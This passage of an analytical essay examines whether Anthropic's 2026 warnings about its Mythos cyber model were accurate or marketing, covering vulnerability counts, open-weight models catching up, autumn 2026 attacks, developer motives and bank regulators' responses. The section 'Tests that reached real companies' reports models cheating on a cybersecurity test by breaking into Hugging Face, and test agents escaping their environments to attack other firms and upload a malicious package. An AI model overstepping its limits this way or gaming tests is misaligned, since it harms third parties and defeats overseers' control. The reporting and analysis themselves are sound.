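He also checked a public scoring system that predicts how likely attackers are to use each flaw. It rated the additional flaws as no less dangerous than earlier ones, and researchers published working exploit code for them at about the usual rate. Attackers still did not use more of them. Mosk suggested that attackers have limited capacity and pick the most rewarding flaws. If so, this reassuring result depends on a limit that a cheap and capable AI model could ease by doing some of the attackers' work.

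Zero-day attacks may still become less frequent. Before the launch, attackers had probably already prepared most of the attacks seen between April and September, and the partners see only about four a month, so six months is too short to detect even a large drop. Mosk also could not see when customers installed the fixes, so his results cover only what firms disclosed and repaired.

### The missing comparison with open release

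The study compares firms that had Mythos with firms that did not, so it does not measure what would have happened if everyone had got the model in April. Smaller software makers, Chinese firms and independent researchers could then have used it to search for flaws, and so could criminals. Mosk's figures show that access helped the chosen defenders, but the value of keeping the model from attackers also depends on how much damage they would have done with it, which the figures cannot show.

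If access to the model roughly doubled the number of flaws a firm found and disclosed, the restriction presumably left many similar flaws in excluded firms' products, including routers and phones that people outside China also use. Mosk compared Anthropic's terms to an export control set by a private company. Whether the restriction was justified despite leaving those flaws depends on how long attackers would otherwise have had to wait for a comparable model.

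### Simpler counts and their limits

Other counts are consistent with Mosk's but have no comparison group. Aldasoro and colleagues reported that monthly security fixes in the Firefox browser rose sixfold after the Mythos announcement. According to Anthropic, Firefox's maker, Mozilla, fixed 271 flaws in a single version while testing Mythos, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. These figures cover only one browser, and the number of fixes should eventually fall again if Mythos was finding flaws that had accumulated over many years.

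Across all software, Aldasoro and colleagues counted about 7 new critical CVEs a day from 2018 to 2021, 10 a day from 2022 to 2025, and almost 20 a day between 1 April and 18 May 2026. They warned that such counts also grow with the software industry and the number of people looking for flaws.

The research group Epoch AI (2026) tracked the high- and critical-severity flaws published by 21 large software makers and open-source projects. Before the Mythos announcement, they had never published more than about 490 in a month. They published around 1,550 in June and 2,500 in July. Epoch AI thought easier discovery almost certainly explained some of the rise, but greater interest in looking for bugs might explain some of it too.

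Extra funding may also explain why organisations found more flaws. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) pointed out that, with Anthropic's usage credits, they may simply have been searching much harder than before. Older models might have done nearly as well with the same budget. The case of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, fits this explanation. Its maintainers had already run several AI scanners over the code, and Mythos then found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl is among the most thoroughly examined programs, so its result is weak evidence about neglected software, but it does suggest that Mythos was not finding flaws wholly beyond the reach of earlier tools.

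Anthropic's own count is the largest and the hardest to check. In May the company said it and about fifty partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in roughly a month. Mosk's estimate implies about 470 additional disclosures a month across the 13 firms he studied. The two figures cover different organisations and severities, but the gap suggests that most of the partners' findings were still private.

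Anthropic gave enough detail about open-source software to test its April estimate of thousands of serious flaws. Mythos had by then rated 6,202 of its findings as high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had examined 1,752 of those and judged 91% to be real flaws, but only 62% to be high or critical. Reviewers had agreed with the model far more often in April's much smaller check, which overstated the model's accuracy. Applying the 62% rate to all 6,202 findings still gives nearly 3,900 serious flaws, which supports the April estimate.

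Open-source maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found the low number of patches suspicious and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without publishing details. Anthropic had already answered part of this criticism. It said maintainers were still within the usual 90 days for a repair, some had probably fixed flaws without announcing it, and others were so overloaded that they had asked the company to slow down. These reasons are plausible, but they expose a weakness in the defensive plan, since the next model could still exploit any flaw that Mythos finds and nobody repairs.

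### How long others took to catch up

Anthropic warned of severe consequences in April without giving a date or a measure of severity, so the warning is hard to disprove. But other models have since caught up, which was a precondition for the harm Anthropic described.

Within weeks, a commercial rival, GPT-5.5, had come close to Mythos Preview on some tests, though Epoch AI found that a few of those comparisons had used an early version of Mythos Preview. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests into one index and estimated that the version partners received was about seven months ahead of the existing trend, while GPT-5.5 was three months ahead. The uncertainty range for Mythos is wide, from 3 to 13 months.

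Open-weight models, which no developer can withdraw, matter more for misuse. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best of them 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed models, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. AISI warned that this gap did not predict when an open model would match Mythos's unusually large jump.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a similar view of GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, judging it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release but behind the American frontier. CAISI and UK AISI then jointly tested another Chinese model, Kimi K3, for their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). According to The Decoder, Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but could not build the hardest exploits, and its safeguards did not stop it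 from helping with attacks. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's report for Epoch AI, found that Z.ai's next model was 6 to 7 months behind the frontier.

An open model later caught up with a Mythos model. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared the two on three new cyber ranges.

| Open-weight model | Weights available in 2026 | Closest comparison on cyber tests |
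|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | June | Claude Opus 4.6 (February) on short tasks, Opus 4.5 (November 2025) on a simulated network |
| Kimi K3 | Planned for late July | Ahead of GLM-5.2, well behind the leading American models |
| GLM-5.3 | By September | Leading closed models of 6 to 7 months earlier |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November | Claude Mythos 5 (June) |

Mythos 5 is modestly stronger than Mythos Preview, the April model, so by this measure anyone could download a rough equal of Preview about seven months after Anthropic announced it. That was slightly sooner than Anthropic had predicted in June. The comparison used only three simulated networks, and Kimi may be weaker at finding new flaws or building difficult exploits. Still, restricting Mythos could give defenders a head start of months rather than years.

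Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, used their spread to test the claim that wide release would be harmful. In early autumn he argued that GLM-5.3 had already crossed the threshold Mythos set, that its weights had been public for over a month, and that little had visibly changed. He concluded that if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos in April, there would have been more attacks, but the world would have been more or less fine. By the end of October he was less comfortable. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), he stood by most of the argument but doubted that "fine" was the right word.

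Lambert's test is useful, but it can't show what would have happened in April, because by the time GLM-5.3 appeared, large software makers had already spent months finding and fixing flaws with Mythos and other tools. A quiet September could mean that the danger had always been exaggerated, or that the head start had worked. As a reason for caution, Lambert noted that Epoch AI had used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could steal files from the computer of any Firefox user who visited it. To cause serious harm with such an exploit, a criminal would still have to attract visitors and make use of the files.

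### The attacks of autumn 2026

Lambert changed his tone because of a run of serious flaws that people had begun to call "Black October". *PHP2Shell* (The Hacker News, 2026) reported two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites, that leaked before fixes were ready. *Max-Severity GitLab Vulnerability Exploited Against Alpine Linux* (Arghire, 2026) described an attack on the developers of the Alpine Linux operating system. Hackers exploited a flaw of the highest possible severity in GitLab, a system for storing and managing code. The flaw let an attacker run code on a server without logging in.

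Britain's National Cyber Security Centre soon reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial models. The agency said the methods were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not new, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

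Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). The daily rate rose from fewer than 7 to about 52. Observers thought many of the attacks involved AI, but breach reports usually record what intruders reached, not which tools they used. One flaw in a popular product can also produce hundreds of reports at once. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks...* (2026).

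These accounts are strong evidence that capable models pose a practical danger, but they support a narrower version of Anthropic's warning than the one many people heard in April. Attacks became more frequent and cheaper, but the British agency did not describe a new kind of attack that ordinary defences could not stop. Price may have mattered as much as skill. In July, Aldasoro and colleagues estimated that a full automated attack would cost $5,000 to $10,000 with Mythos Preview and as little as $50 to $100 with the cheapest, much less capable models.

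The rise in attacks also began before Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out, so attackers did not need an open-weight model as capable as Mythos 5. Restricting Mythos could not have prevented attacks carried out with other models. It may have kept the attacks from being worse, but that can't be determined from a count of attacks. Confirmed data breaches had already jumped in 2025, before Mythos existed, so some increase was likely anyway.

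The largest theft of the autumn is weak evidence for either side. In late October, hackers took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and the FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft...* (2026). Binance's investigators described months of preparation that included sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool. The hijacking encouraged people to treat the theft as an AI attack. The security executive Ori Segal disagreed in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026). He noted that the tool belonged to Binance and that the other steps needed no AI, so only the victim's use of AI was new.

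On that account, the theft illustrates the risk of connecting AI tools to valuable systems more than the risk of releasing powerful models. Lambert added that cryptocurrency firms had suffered large thefts long before these models existed, so such thefts are a poor indicator of new harm.

### Tests that reached real companies

Some models also attacked real companies without any criminal asking them to. In late July, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model had broken into the AI software distributor Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Epoch AI wrote that the models had linked at least three previously unknown flaws across the two companies' systems. Because no tester had prepared these systems, the attack is better evidence of practical capability than another high score in a simulation.

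Anthropic's incidents were less technically impressive. According to Epoch AI, the company said its models had not found or used any complex flaws. *Anthropic's model breakout another wake-up call for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reported that Anthropic's agents had broken out of their test environments three times and attacked other companies. By September Anthropic had disclosed four such cases. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explained that the testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had left the models connected to the internet. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the models had been reckless and had discounted signs that their surroundings were real, but it found no attempt to hide what they did.

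Meta and Google later confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026). Limiting who may use a model does not prevent accidents like these, because the developers and their testers were running the models.

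## Whether the developers' interests explain the claims

Anthropic's warning about Mythos also advertised the model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this "fear-based marketing", and critics with no AI model to sell have said much the same. The full argument has five premises: a dangerous model sounds like a powerful one, limited supply raises demand, a warning about attacks helps to sell protection against them, public fear leads to rules that suit large companies, and Anthropic was approaching a share sale. If all five are true, Anthropic had good reason to make its April announcement even if Mythos was an ordinary model.

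### Danger as advertising

To illustrate the first premise, Newport quoted the commentator Mo Bitar, who compared Anthropic's launches to Apple's yearly iPhone events, except that "the product is existential dread". Newport thought the danger was not new. In 2024, Richard Fang and colleagues at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign had reported that OpenAI's GPT-4 could exploit 87% of the known flaws they gave it. When Anthropic released Opus 4.6, it said its staff had used the model to find over 500 zero-days, some decades old. It said almost the same about Mythos, but with "thousands" instead of 500. On one well-known security test, Mythos scored 83.1% and Opus 4.6 scored 66.6%, which Newport considered solid incremental progress.

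That gap is larger than it sounds, because Mythos failed about half as many tasks. Mythos later succeeded about ten times as often as Opus 4.6 on ExploitGym, the test of building exploits. Newport was right that finding flaws with AI was not new, but wrong to suggest that Mythos might be little more than Opus 4.6 tuned for a few tests. One of his readers also pointed out that he had counted one small-model experiment twice, crediting it once to Fort and once to Hugging Face's chief executive, who had only shared it. Newport has no competing model to sell, but he writes for people who want less distraction from technology, and they may welcome an account that plays down Mythos.

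The essay *Against Credulous AI Hype*, posted on an effective altruism forum, argues more broadly that people should read the documents accompanying a new model as advertising to customers and investors, because each model costs billions of dollars and may attract billions more. The podcaster Rob Wiblin, for example, had told his audience that Mythos could turn bugs in the Firefox browser into serious attacks 72% of the time, compared with 1% for Opus 4.6. But the test used an imitation of Firefox without some critical defences, and nearly all the successes relied on two bugs that Firefox's maker had since fixed. Without those two bugs, Mythos fully succeeded 4.4% of the time.

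The example shows how a true number can be misleading by the time it reaches the public. But Anthropic itself removed the two bugs, ran the test again and reported the much lower figure, which a company that wanted only to advertise would have left out.

Scarcity is harder to assess as a motive. The law firm CMS noted in *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* that the announcement was certain to excite customers about the model's eventual release. CMS saw some truth in the charge that it was a publicity stunt, but thought dismissing the warning would be "naïve and dangerous". When Anthropic later released Fable 5, it charged twice as much as for its Opus models, according to Axios. The higher price could reflect eager customers, higher running costs or a better product.

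The technology analyst Ben Thompson suggested in Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute* that limiting a model to about fifty chosen organisations could let Anthropic charge high prices for longer, because the model would be much harder to copy by distillation. Competitors use distillation to copy some of a stronger model's skill by training a weaker model on its answers. Anthropic had accused three Chinese laboratories of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

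The warning also appealed to people who buy security products. Paulo Shakarian, a professor of artificial intelligence at Syracuse University, thought working with a closed group of partners "plays really well with the chief security officers of the world", as Nolan (2026) reported in *What Anthropic's too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO*. He considered Project Glasswing both a responsible safety measure and good brand-building.

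Bruce Schneier was blunter, writing in *On Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing* (2026) that the announcement was "very much a PR play by Anthropic—and it worked". He complained that reporters were repeating the company's talking points, and later said in *Claude Mythos Is Mostly "Marketing Hype"* that many smaller models were just as capable. Yet he also argued, in *Mythos Sets the World on Edge*, that a technology able to find thousands of exploitable flaws should not depend on its creators' judgement alone. These positions are compatible if he doubts Anthropic's lead more than the danger. Schneier also has a cause to promote, since he has long argued for more public control over technology.

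OpenAI's executives had the most obvious stake. According to the newsletter Universe of AI, the company's chief revenue officer wrote in a memo to employees, leaked to CNBC, that Anthropic's strategy relied on fear, restricted access and the belief that "a small group of elites" should control the technology. The officer also worried in the memo that Claude had "become a religion" among software developers. A sales chief who is losing customers to a competitor has a strong incentive to describe that competitor's caution as a tactic.

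The approaching share sale made good publicity more valuable to Anthropic. In April, Nolan put the company's value at around $380 billion and reported that it was preparing to list its shares that year. *Against Credulous AI Hype* suspected that Anthropic was building excitement for a model that was not ready. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic released Fable 5 just over a week after filing confidentially for the sale. Dianne Na Penn, who runs product management for Anthropic's research, told Fortune that the timing was "very much due to" greater confidence in the safeguards.

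Nobody outside the company can tell from the dates which consideration came first. Danger is also awkward to present to shareholders. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* satirised this by drafting a list of risk factors for the AI companies, beginning with the possible collapse of civilisation.

### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump on technology, has argued for years that Anthropic uses fear to win favourable rules. In October 2025, six months before the Mythos announcement, he accused the company of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Regulatory capture usually means that a company gets the government to regulate in its interest, for instance by burdening its competitors. Clark called Sacks's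 attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas.

Sacks's argument depends on fixed costs. After Amodei proposed mandatory risk assessments and independent audits in November 2026, Sacks replied that these were costs "that big labs can absorb" but that makers of small custom models could not, as VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*. Suppose the rules cost every developer $10 million a year. That is a fifth of the revenue of a start-up with sales of $50 million, but a very small share of Anthropic's.

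Amodei had answered this objection in August, saying that Anthropic tried hard to propose rules that slow down leading developers and help smaller ones, according to *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026). Many of the rules it had supported exempted companies whose revenue or spending on training fell below a threshold, or applied only to the most capable models. An exempt start-up would not pay the $10 million, so Sacks's mechanism would not affect it.

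But the exemptions may be hard to keep. Anthropic has warned that dangerous skills will spread to many other developers, and safety advocates told lawmakers long ago that small, downloadable models also carry risks. A government that takes those warnings seriously will be less willing to exempt small developers. Sacks's prediction could then come true even if Anthropic never intended it.

Kahn, who edits Fortune's AI coverage, thought Sacks exaggerated the effect on competition. San Francisco, for example, has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety and labour rules, although large chains probably find those rules easier to follow. The comparison is more reassuring about ordinary inspections than about a system in which companies wait for permission before each release. Sacks predicted long queues for approval under what he called "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that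 issue driving licences.

Sacks has an interest in the outcome too. He made much of his fortune by investing in technology companies, as Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI* noted, and strict rules could burden such companies. He has not always been sure that Anthropic wants to shut out competitors. On a podcast in March 2026, he suggested that it might be acting from ideology instead, according to the advocacy group MRC Free Speech America (2026). If so, its leaders believe their warnings, and the complaint against them is that they are mistaken.

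If Anthropic hoped that fear would bring it political favour, the results have been poor. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reported that lawmakers and officials, including some who support the industry, wished its leaders would stop talking about catastrophe. Senator Bernie Moreno complained to Amodei in a letter about his "panic-inducing commentary", and the Federal Trade Commission was developing an investigation of Anthropic and OpenAI. The investor Gavin Baker blamed Amodei for turning the public against AI and so increasing opposition to the data centres that every developer needs. Amodei told him that the public distrusted AI companies mainly because they had not yet delivered the benefits they promised.

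This does not refute Sacks, since a company can pursue a strategy that fails. But his theory explains Anthropic's years of lobbying much better than its decision about Mythos, because the company could have demanded strict laws while selling the model to everyone.

### Whether Anthropic lacked computing power

Another explanation is that Anthropic didn't have enough computers to offer Mythos widely. A larger model needs more computing for each answer. In a draft that leaked in March, Anthropic called Mythos "a large, compute-intensive model" and said it would have to become "much more efficient before any general release", according to The Information's *Anthropic in Talks With Samsung to Manufacture Custom AI Chip*. The Information also reported that Claude had become less reliable as demand outgrew the company's servers.

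Thompson described the problem as one of opportunity cost. The chips are already paid for and will run all day regardless, so using them to serve Mythos means giving up other work they could do. Anthropic was already short of capacity for its existing models, and some customers were complaining that Claude had got worse. Offering a model that needs much more computing power to subscribers who pay a flat monthly fee would have used up capacity without bringing in more money from them.

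Richard Whaling, lead researcher at the security start-up Charlemagne Labs, told Nolan that he shared Anthropic's concern about misuse but thought the company probably also lacked the chips to offer Mythos widely.

Within days of the announcement, OpenAI told investors that its early spending on data centres had given it an advantage over Anthropic, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tells Investors It Has Computing Advantage Over Anthropic* (2026). It said it had 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity available in 2025, three times as much as the year before. The Edge Singapore reported that the note to investors also cited Thompson's suggestion that a computing shortage might have affected the Mythos decision. OpenAI was repeating an outsider's inference at a time when it needed to justify spending that some critics considered excessive.

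The White House also questioned Anthropic's computing capacity in late April, when it opposed the company's plan to add about 70 organisations to the 50 that already had Mythos. An official said the government feared misuse and doubted that Anthropic could serve 120 organisations without slowing the government's own use of the model, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Anthropic's spokesperson replied, "Compute is not a constraint", in a statement quoted by Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

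The spokesperson was responding only to a report about 70 more organisations, and a company can have enough capacity for them without having enough for millions of subscribers. Lee (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI* that Anthropic also said more broadly that safety was its only motive. This is hard to believe in full, because the company's own draft had listed efficiency as a condition for general release.

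A shortage of chips cannot explain everything Anthropic did, though. It would account for the small number of partners in April, but not for the rule that they could use Mythos only for cybersecurity, because a given amount of computing takes up the same capacity whether a partner is searching for flaws or drafting contracts. The explanation is weaker still for the period after June, when anyone could pay to use the same underlying model, released as Fable 5. Its safeguards sent only a small share of requests to an older model, which would have saved very little capacity.

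A lack of computing power was therefore probably one reason for the narrow launch in April, and perhaps a large one. The later limits on cyberattacks need another explanation, and fear of misuse is the simplest.

### Whether withholding the model was costly

People who believe Anthropic often point to the money it gave up by not releasing the model widely. Wiblin called the decision "quite a costly one" and thought the model could have raised the company's annual revenue into the hundreds of billions of dollars. If Anthropic really gave up that much, its warning would look like a costly signal.

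A signal is convincing only if sending it would cost a liar more than an honest person. A ten-year guarantee on a kettle, for example, costs little to the maker of a sturdy kettle and a lot to the maker of a flimsy one. Withholding an AI model has the opposite effect. A company with a remarkable model loses large sales, while a company whose new model is ordinary loses almost nothing, because its customers can get much the same from the old one.

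Withholding Mythos was therefore poor evidence that the model was powerful. It is better evidence of what the company feared, but only if tests have shown that the model was worth selling. Tests by AISI and academic researchers showed that it was. The remaining question is how much Anthropic gave up by withholding it.

Wiblin's estimate was an extrapolation. *Against Credulous AI Hype* dismissed it as marketing for investors, but a commenter replied that Anthropic's revenue had tripled in three months and would approach $100 billion if it tripled again. The company's reported annualized sales kept growing while Mythos was not on general sale.

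| Date | Reported annual rate of revenue |
|---|---|
| End of 2025 | $9 billion |
| End of February 2026 | $19 billion |
| Early April 2026 | $30 billion |
| May 2026 | $47 billion |
| August 2026 | $65 billion |

Anthropic's sales grew while it restricted Mythos, though they might have grown faster if the model had been on the market.

Amodei made his own estimate in October, when he listed nine decisions that he said had cost Anthropic money and made AI safer. Constantin (2026) reported in *I take responsibility* that Amodei said the company had Mythos-class models in February and did not make them generally available until June. He thought the company had probably "sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Part of those four months was ordinary preparation, because every developer tests a model before selling it. Only nine weeks passed between the April announcement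 and the release of Fable 5.

The terms of the April release also kept down the cost to Anthropic of restricting Mythos. Partners were to pay for the model once their free credits ran out, and the full $100 million in credits was worth little more than one day of Anthropic's revenue at the April rate. The company had said from the start that it hoped to offer models of this strength widely, so it was only postponing most of the sales. Postponement is expensive mainly if a competitor takes the customers in the meantime, which was a real risk because OpenAI released GPT-5.5 within weeks.

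The two main arguments about Anthropic's motives also weaken each other. Waiting cost the company a lot if it had enough computing power to sell Mythos at once, but much less if it would have had to take chips away from paying customers to serve the new model. The evidence of a shortage is good enough that the restriction looks like a moderate sacrifice, much smaller than the one Wiblin described.

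A share sale might eventually produce better evidence. The State of AI, a website about the industry, argued that warnings had done Anthropic little harm for five years because they set it apart as the careful laboratory, whereas a company is legally liable for what it says in a share prospectus. But lawyers worry most about leaving a risk out, so a prospectus usually lists many unlikely ones. A specific statement about what a model can do, or about sales lost by withholding it, would be more informative than another general warning about catastrophe.

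### Claims that outsiders could check

Another reply to the marketing argument is that false claims would have been foolish. One commenter on *Against Credulous AI Hype* reasoned that if Anthropic had not found serious flaws in every major operating system and browser, this was "a very weird marketing ploy", because people would soon find out. Anthropic had named partners that had their own security experts, published hashes of its unpatched findings and promised a public report within 90 days.

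This is a strong reason to doubt that developers invent their claims outright, but a weaker reason to doubt that they exaggerate, because exaggeration rarely brings the same embarrassment. In May, reviewers agreed with only 62% of the model's high and critical ratings, but there were still thousands of serious flaws, and the lower accuracy did the company little visible harm. A developer that expects outsiders to check its work has good reason to get the central fact right, but it can still choose the most flattering comparison or describe a narrow lead as a broad one.

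The warning also made Anthropic's mistakes more damaging. The Next Web reported that a small group in a private online forum gained unauthorised access to Mythos on the day of the announcement. This would have been a minor lapse with an ordinary model, but it made Anthropic look careless because the company had just described Mythos as a threat to the world's software.

OpenAI's later conduct has weakened its criticism of Anthropic. Nolan reported in April that OpenAI was already planning a restricted release of a security product. In August it said its unreleased Astra model posed "critical" cybersecurity risks. It had also paused parts of its AI training for two weeks after its models broke into Hugging Face, and some of its largest training runs were still on hold, according to Kahn. The following month, OpenAI and the three other largest laboratories endorsed slower development even at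 a cost, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.

By 30 November, Altman was warning of worse dangers than the ones he had mocked. He and his co-founder Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human intelligence. They wrote that even a perfectly aligned system may be "beyond our control".

Imitation is ambiguous evidence, because companies copy advertising that works. OpenAI was also preparing a share sale, so it had much the same motives as Anthropic. The pause in training is more persuasive than the statements, because it delayed OpenAI's future products while competitors kept working, and it followed a real break-in. But OpenAI itself reported the pause, and outsiders cannot easily tell how much work stopped.

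### How far a motive should change belief

A motive to exaggerate is a reason to give a statement less weight. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 300 of 1,000 new models are true advances and the other 700 are ordinary. An observer who knows nothing else about a particular model should be 30% confident that it is an advance. Suppose also that developers call 90% of the true advances too dangerous to release and, because they want publicity, say the same of 30% of the ordinary models.

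The observer will hear 270 announcements about true advances and 210 about ordinary models. An announcement should therefore raise the observer's confidence that a model is a true advance from 30% to about 56%, which still leaves plenty of doubt. Now suppose an outside laboratory tests all 480 models, and true advances pass 90% of the time while ordinary models pass 10% of the time. Then 243 true advances and 21 ordinary models pass, so a model that passes has about a 92% chance of being a true advance.

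If the motive were so strong that developers of ordinary models made the announcement as often as developers of dangerous ones, the announcement would provide no evidence, and confidence would stay at 30%. The outside test would still raise confidence to about 79%. Someone who considers Anthropic's statements pure advertising can therefore ignore them and still be persuaded by AISI's results.

The calculation assumes that the test is independent of the announcement. If a developer chose the tasks, ordinary models would pass more often, so a pass would be weaker evidence. Sceptical evidence has to be independent too. OpenAI's note to investors added little to Thompson's suggestion about computing power because it cited him, and the experiment that Newport counted twice is only one piece of evidence.

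The 92% also applies only to what the model can do. Outsiders are much less able to test whether wide access would cause serious damage or whether a restriction would prevent it, so a developer's motives matter most on those two questions.

A warning can be profitable for a developer and still be sincere and correct. Thompson accused Anthropic of using disaster as a marketing tool and compared it to the boy who cried wolf, but he added that the wolf did come in the story. He supported letting defenders use Mythos first because he thought that if this model was not a major threat to security, a later one would be.

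## How central banks and financial supervisors responded

Central banks and financial supervisors were alarmed by Anthropic's warning in April 2026, but in the first week they seem to have had little information beyond the company's own account. Their alarm looked like independent support for the warning because they have no AI model to sell. How much support it gave depends on what they knew when they acted.

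### The April meetings

On 7 April, the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell met the heads of large banks at the Treasury. Bloomberg reported that the chief executives of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs attended. Jamie Dimon of JPMorganChase, the only bank among Anthropic's launch partners, could not attend. Regulators class all the invited banks as systemically important, which means that trouble at any one could damage the wider financial system.

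Most of these details came from people who spoke anonymously. The Federal Reserve declined to comment and the Treasury did not reply. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, confirmed the meeting on the record. He told Fox News that the bankers were already in town for other meetings, and that Bessent had brought them over and gone through the cyber risks, according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026). His account makes the meeting sound more routine than an emergency summons, though Bloomberg's sources said the officials had arranged it at short notice.

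A source told Reuters, in a report carried by Claims Journal, that Anthropic had briefed senior officials before the launch. Neither news report mentions a government test of the model, and AISI did not publish its results until 13 April. The meeting is therefore good evidence that Bessent and Powell took the warning seriously, but not that they had checked it. They had no obvious reason to favour the company, since the Pentagon had labelled it a supply-chain risk and it was fighting that label in court.

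Hassett also said Anthropic had agreed to hold the model back "until our officials have figured everything out". Anthropic, however, had presented the restriction as its own choice and tied wider access to better safeguards, not to official approval.

The Canadian Financial Sector Resiliency Group, which includes the central bank, the finance ministry, the deposit insurer and the six largest banks, met on 10 April. The group meets regularly, but a finance ministry spokesperson said the release of Mythos had "hastened" this meeting, according to CP24's *Anthropic's new AI model is too dangerous to release to public*. Reuters reported on 15 April that the European Central Bank (ECB) planned to question bankers about the model. Aldasoro and colleagues later cited the Reuters story, which relied on one source.

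The most quoted official remark came from Andrew Bailey, Governor of the Bank of England. *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (Bruce, 2026) reported his view that Anthropic might have discovered how to "crack the whole cyber risk world open". At the time, the Bank was rejecting a charge from Parliament's Treasury Committee that it had taken a "wait-and-see" approach to AI. Its defence mostly concerned whether AI trading agents might all sell at once in a crisis. On 1 April its Financial Policy Committee had said that firms were not yet using advanced AI in ways that threatened the financial system. Mythos shifted the Bank's attention from banks' own use of AI to possible attacks using it.

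On 22 April, a British industry group said the financial sector was "prepared" for the new models. Bloomberg Law's *UK Banks 'Prepared' for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026) identified it as the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group, which the Bank of England convenes and belongs to. Days earlier, the Bank's Governor had said that Anthropic might have cracked cyber risk open. The group may only have meant that banks already had plans for disruption. Two months later, it issued guidance on how firms should prepare for frontier AI (the most advanced models), which suggests there was still plenty to do.

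### From advice to a deadline

In a joint statement on 15 May, the British finance ministry, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority said the cyber skills of frontier AI models were "already exceeding what a skilled practitioner could achieve", and at greater speed and lower cost, according to Insurance Journal's *UK Firms Should Take Steps to Limit Risks From Frontier AI Models* (2026). Their advice, which fell within existing rules, was that firms should make sure their boards understood the risk, fix flaws faster, check on suppliers and practise recovering from an attack.

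Four days later the G7's finance ministers and central bank governors promised in a communiqué to share more information, identify good practice and map the cyber risks from AI models. Aldasoro and colleagues, who summarised the communiqué, described no new obligations for banks.

The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors risks to the EU's financial system as a whole, rated systemic cyber risk "elevated" in March. In June it raised the rating to "severe", according to its press release, *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026). It adopted a formal warning on 25 June and published it on 7 July. The *Warning of the European Systemic Risk Board of 25 June 2026* (2026) calls frontier AI models a source of systemic risk and urges the authorities to reflect this in their supervision, but sets no deadline of its own.

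The ECB supplied one the same day. Claudia Buch, who chairs its Supervisory Board, wrote to the chief executives of the large banks that the ECB supervises directly. Buch (2026), in *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, told each bank to assess the threat without delay and submit an action plan by 31 October, with measures, budgets, named responsibilities and dates. In the short term, she wanted banks to do the following:

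- protect systems that face the internet
- install patches faster and in larger numbers
- improve their monitoring for intruders
- check whether suppliers could keep up

Over a longer period, banks were to replace old technology and practise recovering from attacks. To free up staff for this work, the ECB postponed its annual questionnaire on IT risk from September to February 2027.

Regulation Tomorrow noted that the EU's three supervisory authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets backed the ESRB's warning. Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, also issued warnings and assigned more staff and money to cyber supervision, according to A&O Shearman's *ECB requires significant institutions to address AI enabled cybersecurity threats*.

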